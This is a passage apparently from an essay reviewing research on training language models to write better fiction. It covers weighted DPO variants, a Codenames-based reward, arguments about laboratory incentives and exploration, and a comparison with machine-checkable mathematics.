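Other remedies change how the model is trained. Ismayilzada and colleagues start from direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the writing model on preference pairs without a separate reward model. An earlier variant, diversified DPO, multiplies each pair's penalty by a measure of how much the preferred text differs from other preferred texts for the same prompt. A pair whose preferred text scores 0.8 on this measure therefore counts four times as much as one whose preferred text scores 0.2.

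Ismayilzada and colleagues extend the weight to

weight = λ_d × diversity + λ_n × novelty + λ_s × surprise + λ_q × quality

where the λ values set how much each property counts. Novelty depends on how widely the meanings of a text's words are spread, compared with other preferred texts. Surprise is perplexity, and quality is a reward model's score.

The trained models produced more novel, varied and surprising text than models trained by ordinary DPO, with little loss of quality. Adding the quality term raised quality but weakened the other gains. In the blind test, the version without the quality term did better than the version with all four terms.

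The researchers avoided disagreement by training only on examples whose creativity scores had full agreement. They also noticed that the models were more likely to produce toxic text, even when the prompt did not ask for it.

### Codenames as a checkable substitute

Deshpande and colleagues replace the diffuse target with a word game. In Codenames, one player sees which words on a board are targets and gives a one-word clue to a partner, who has to guess them. The clue must connect several targets without suggesting the other words. The researchers train a model on both roles. When it gives the clue, a separate model with fixed weights makes the guesses. The reward is

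targets guessed / all targets − other words guessed / all other words − guesses not on the board / all guesses

Suppose the targets are "net", "anchor", "tide" and "gull", the other words are "ring", "veil" and "cake", and the clue is "harbour". If the partner guesses "net", "anchor", "tide" and "ring", the reward is 3/4 − 1/3, or about 0.42, which can be calculated without anyone judging whether the clue was creative.

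After training, the largest model (8 billion parameters) improved on 20 of 23 measures of creativity. Most of the gains were small; for instance, its score on EQ-Bench's story test rose from 48.2 to 48.8 out of 100. The two smaller models improved more at mathematics and science, but used a much narrower vocabulary when asked to list unrelated words.

Deshpande and colleagues did not train a comparison model on a different checkable task, so the gains may have little to do with word association. The game also rewards associations that another model can follow. Writers need to make such associations too, but that skill isn't enough to judge whether the harbour story should end with the sale of the boat.

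### What laboratories reward

In *Why AI writing is mid*, written when GPT-5 was among the leading models, Lambert argues that developers could train a model to be a great writer but have little reason to. They balance style against helpfulness, clarity and other aims that are easier to measure. They train models to be neutral, although good writing often has a strong opinion. They often pay people per item to create training data, which discourages slow and complex work.

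Lambert also thinks no company will give up performance in mathematics or coding for slightly better prose. His example is GPT-4.5, which wrote somewhat better than other models but was slow and expensive to run, so OpenAI soon withdrew it.

If Lambert is right, a project devoted to AI writing should improve it with existing methods. The fifty-author experiment supports this, since fine-tuning changed which writing trained writers preferred, even with GPT-4o. But the experiment used short passages with the events already supplied.

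The galactic stories are evidence that incentives are not the whole explanation. Baldo and colleagues trained that model only to write stories, so its training had no competing aim. The stories still got worse when they continued training it against the reward model.

### How models explore

Another argument compares how people and models acquire taste. Writers learn from feedback that is late, partial and inconsistent, so noisy feedback alone can't explain why models lag behind them. But writers also choose their subjects, abandon drafts, and find out later which choices were worth making, whereas a language model spends most of its training predicting text that other people chose to write. Reinforcement learning can then strengthen only the choices the model tries.

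Gurung and Lapata's experiment gives this argument some support, because training a model to plan chapters led to better chapters. But their planner worked from a synopsis, so it made few of the choices a novelist makes.

A stronger test would be to train two copies of a model on the same number of verdicts from the same readers. One copy would choose its own subjects and decide which drafts to abandon, while the other would write to supplied outlines. If both could then plan new stories equally well, the argument would be much weaker.

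### How well the strongest models write

Experts have mostly judged AI fiction unfavourably when the model received only an ordinary request. *Fabula* (2026), a paper on a storytelling tool built with writers, lists the usual complaints: repetition, clichés, a lack of subtext, and predictable endings with a moral. It adds that newer models seem to be improving.

The best blind comparisons with trained writers used GPT-4o and other models that are well out of date, so they can't show how an editor would judge a story from Claude Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra.

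*Frontier models need only one text* (2026) tests newer systems, including models released in September 2026. It reports that leading models can tell from a single text whether a person or an AI wrote it. AI prose therefore still has recognisable features, at least to other models. But recognisable prose isn't necessarily worse. David Foster Wallace's style, for example, is both distinctive and admired. It is uncertain how good the strongest models' unedited fiction was in late 2026.

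### The comparison with mathematics

Progress is much easier to establish in mathematics than in creative work. In 2026 AI models solved several famous open problems, and researchers can write such proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

An exact check makes rare successes useful. If a model has a one in a thousand chance of proving a theorem, 5,000 independent attempts give it a 99% chance of succeeding at least once, and the checker will identify any valid proof. A story judge can't reliably identify rare successes; new readers agreed with LitBench's reward model only 56.4% of the time.

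Even in mathematics, checking whether a proof is correct covers only part of what people value. Two proofs of the same theorem can both pass, although a reader would presumably prefer the shorter one. Whether a proof is elegant or explains why the theorem is true may be as diffuse a target as whether a story is good.

Models are also improving where scoring is difficult, according to METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems (*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*, November 2026). This is evidence against the idea that models improve only at what a program can check.

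But a task can be hard to score even when its target isn't diffuse. Experts might need days to assess a piece of research and still agree about it. The harbour story has a diffuse target because the editor and the union organiser never agree about it, even though each can judge it in minutes. METR's finding therefore doesn't show that models are getting better at fiction.

The contrast with mathematics fits the claim that learned rewards break down, since a sound checker stays reliable under far more training. It also fits Lambert's account, because laboratories have put more effort into mathematics than into prose. The contrast alone can't distinguish between these explanations, or show that disagreement among readers limits training on fiction.

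To isolate the effect of disagreement, researchers could train one copy of a model on a single editor's choices between short passages, and another on the same number of choices by readers with very different tastes. At regular intervals during training, the people who supplied the choices would judge new passages from their copy. If the editor's copy kept improving for longer, disagreement would be limiting training. If both copies peaked at about the same point, the learned reward would be the more likely cause of the peak.
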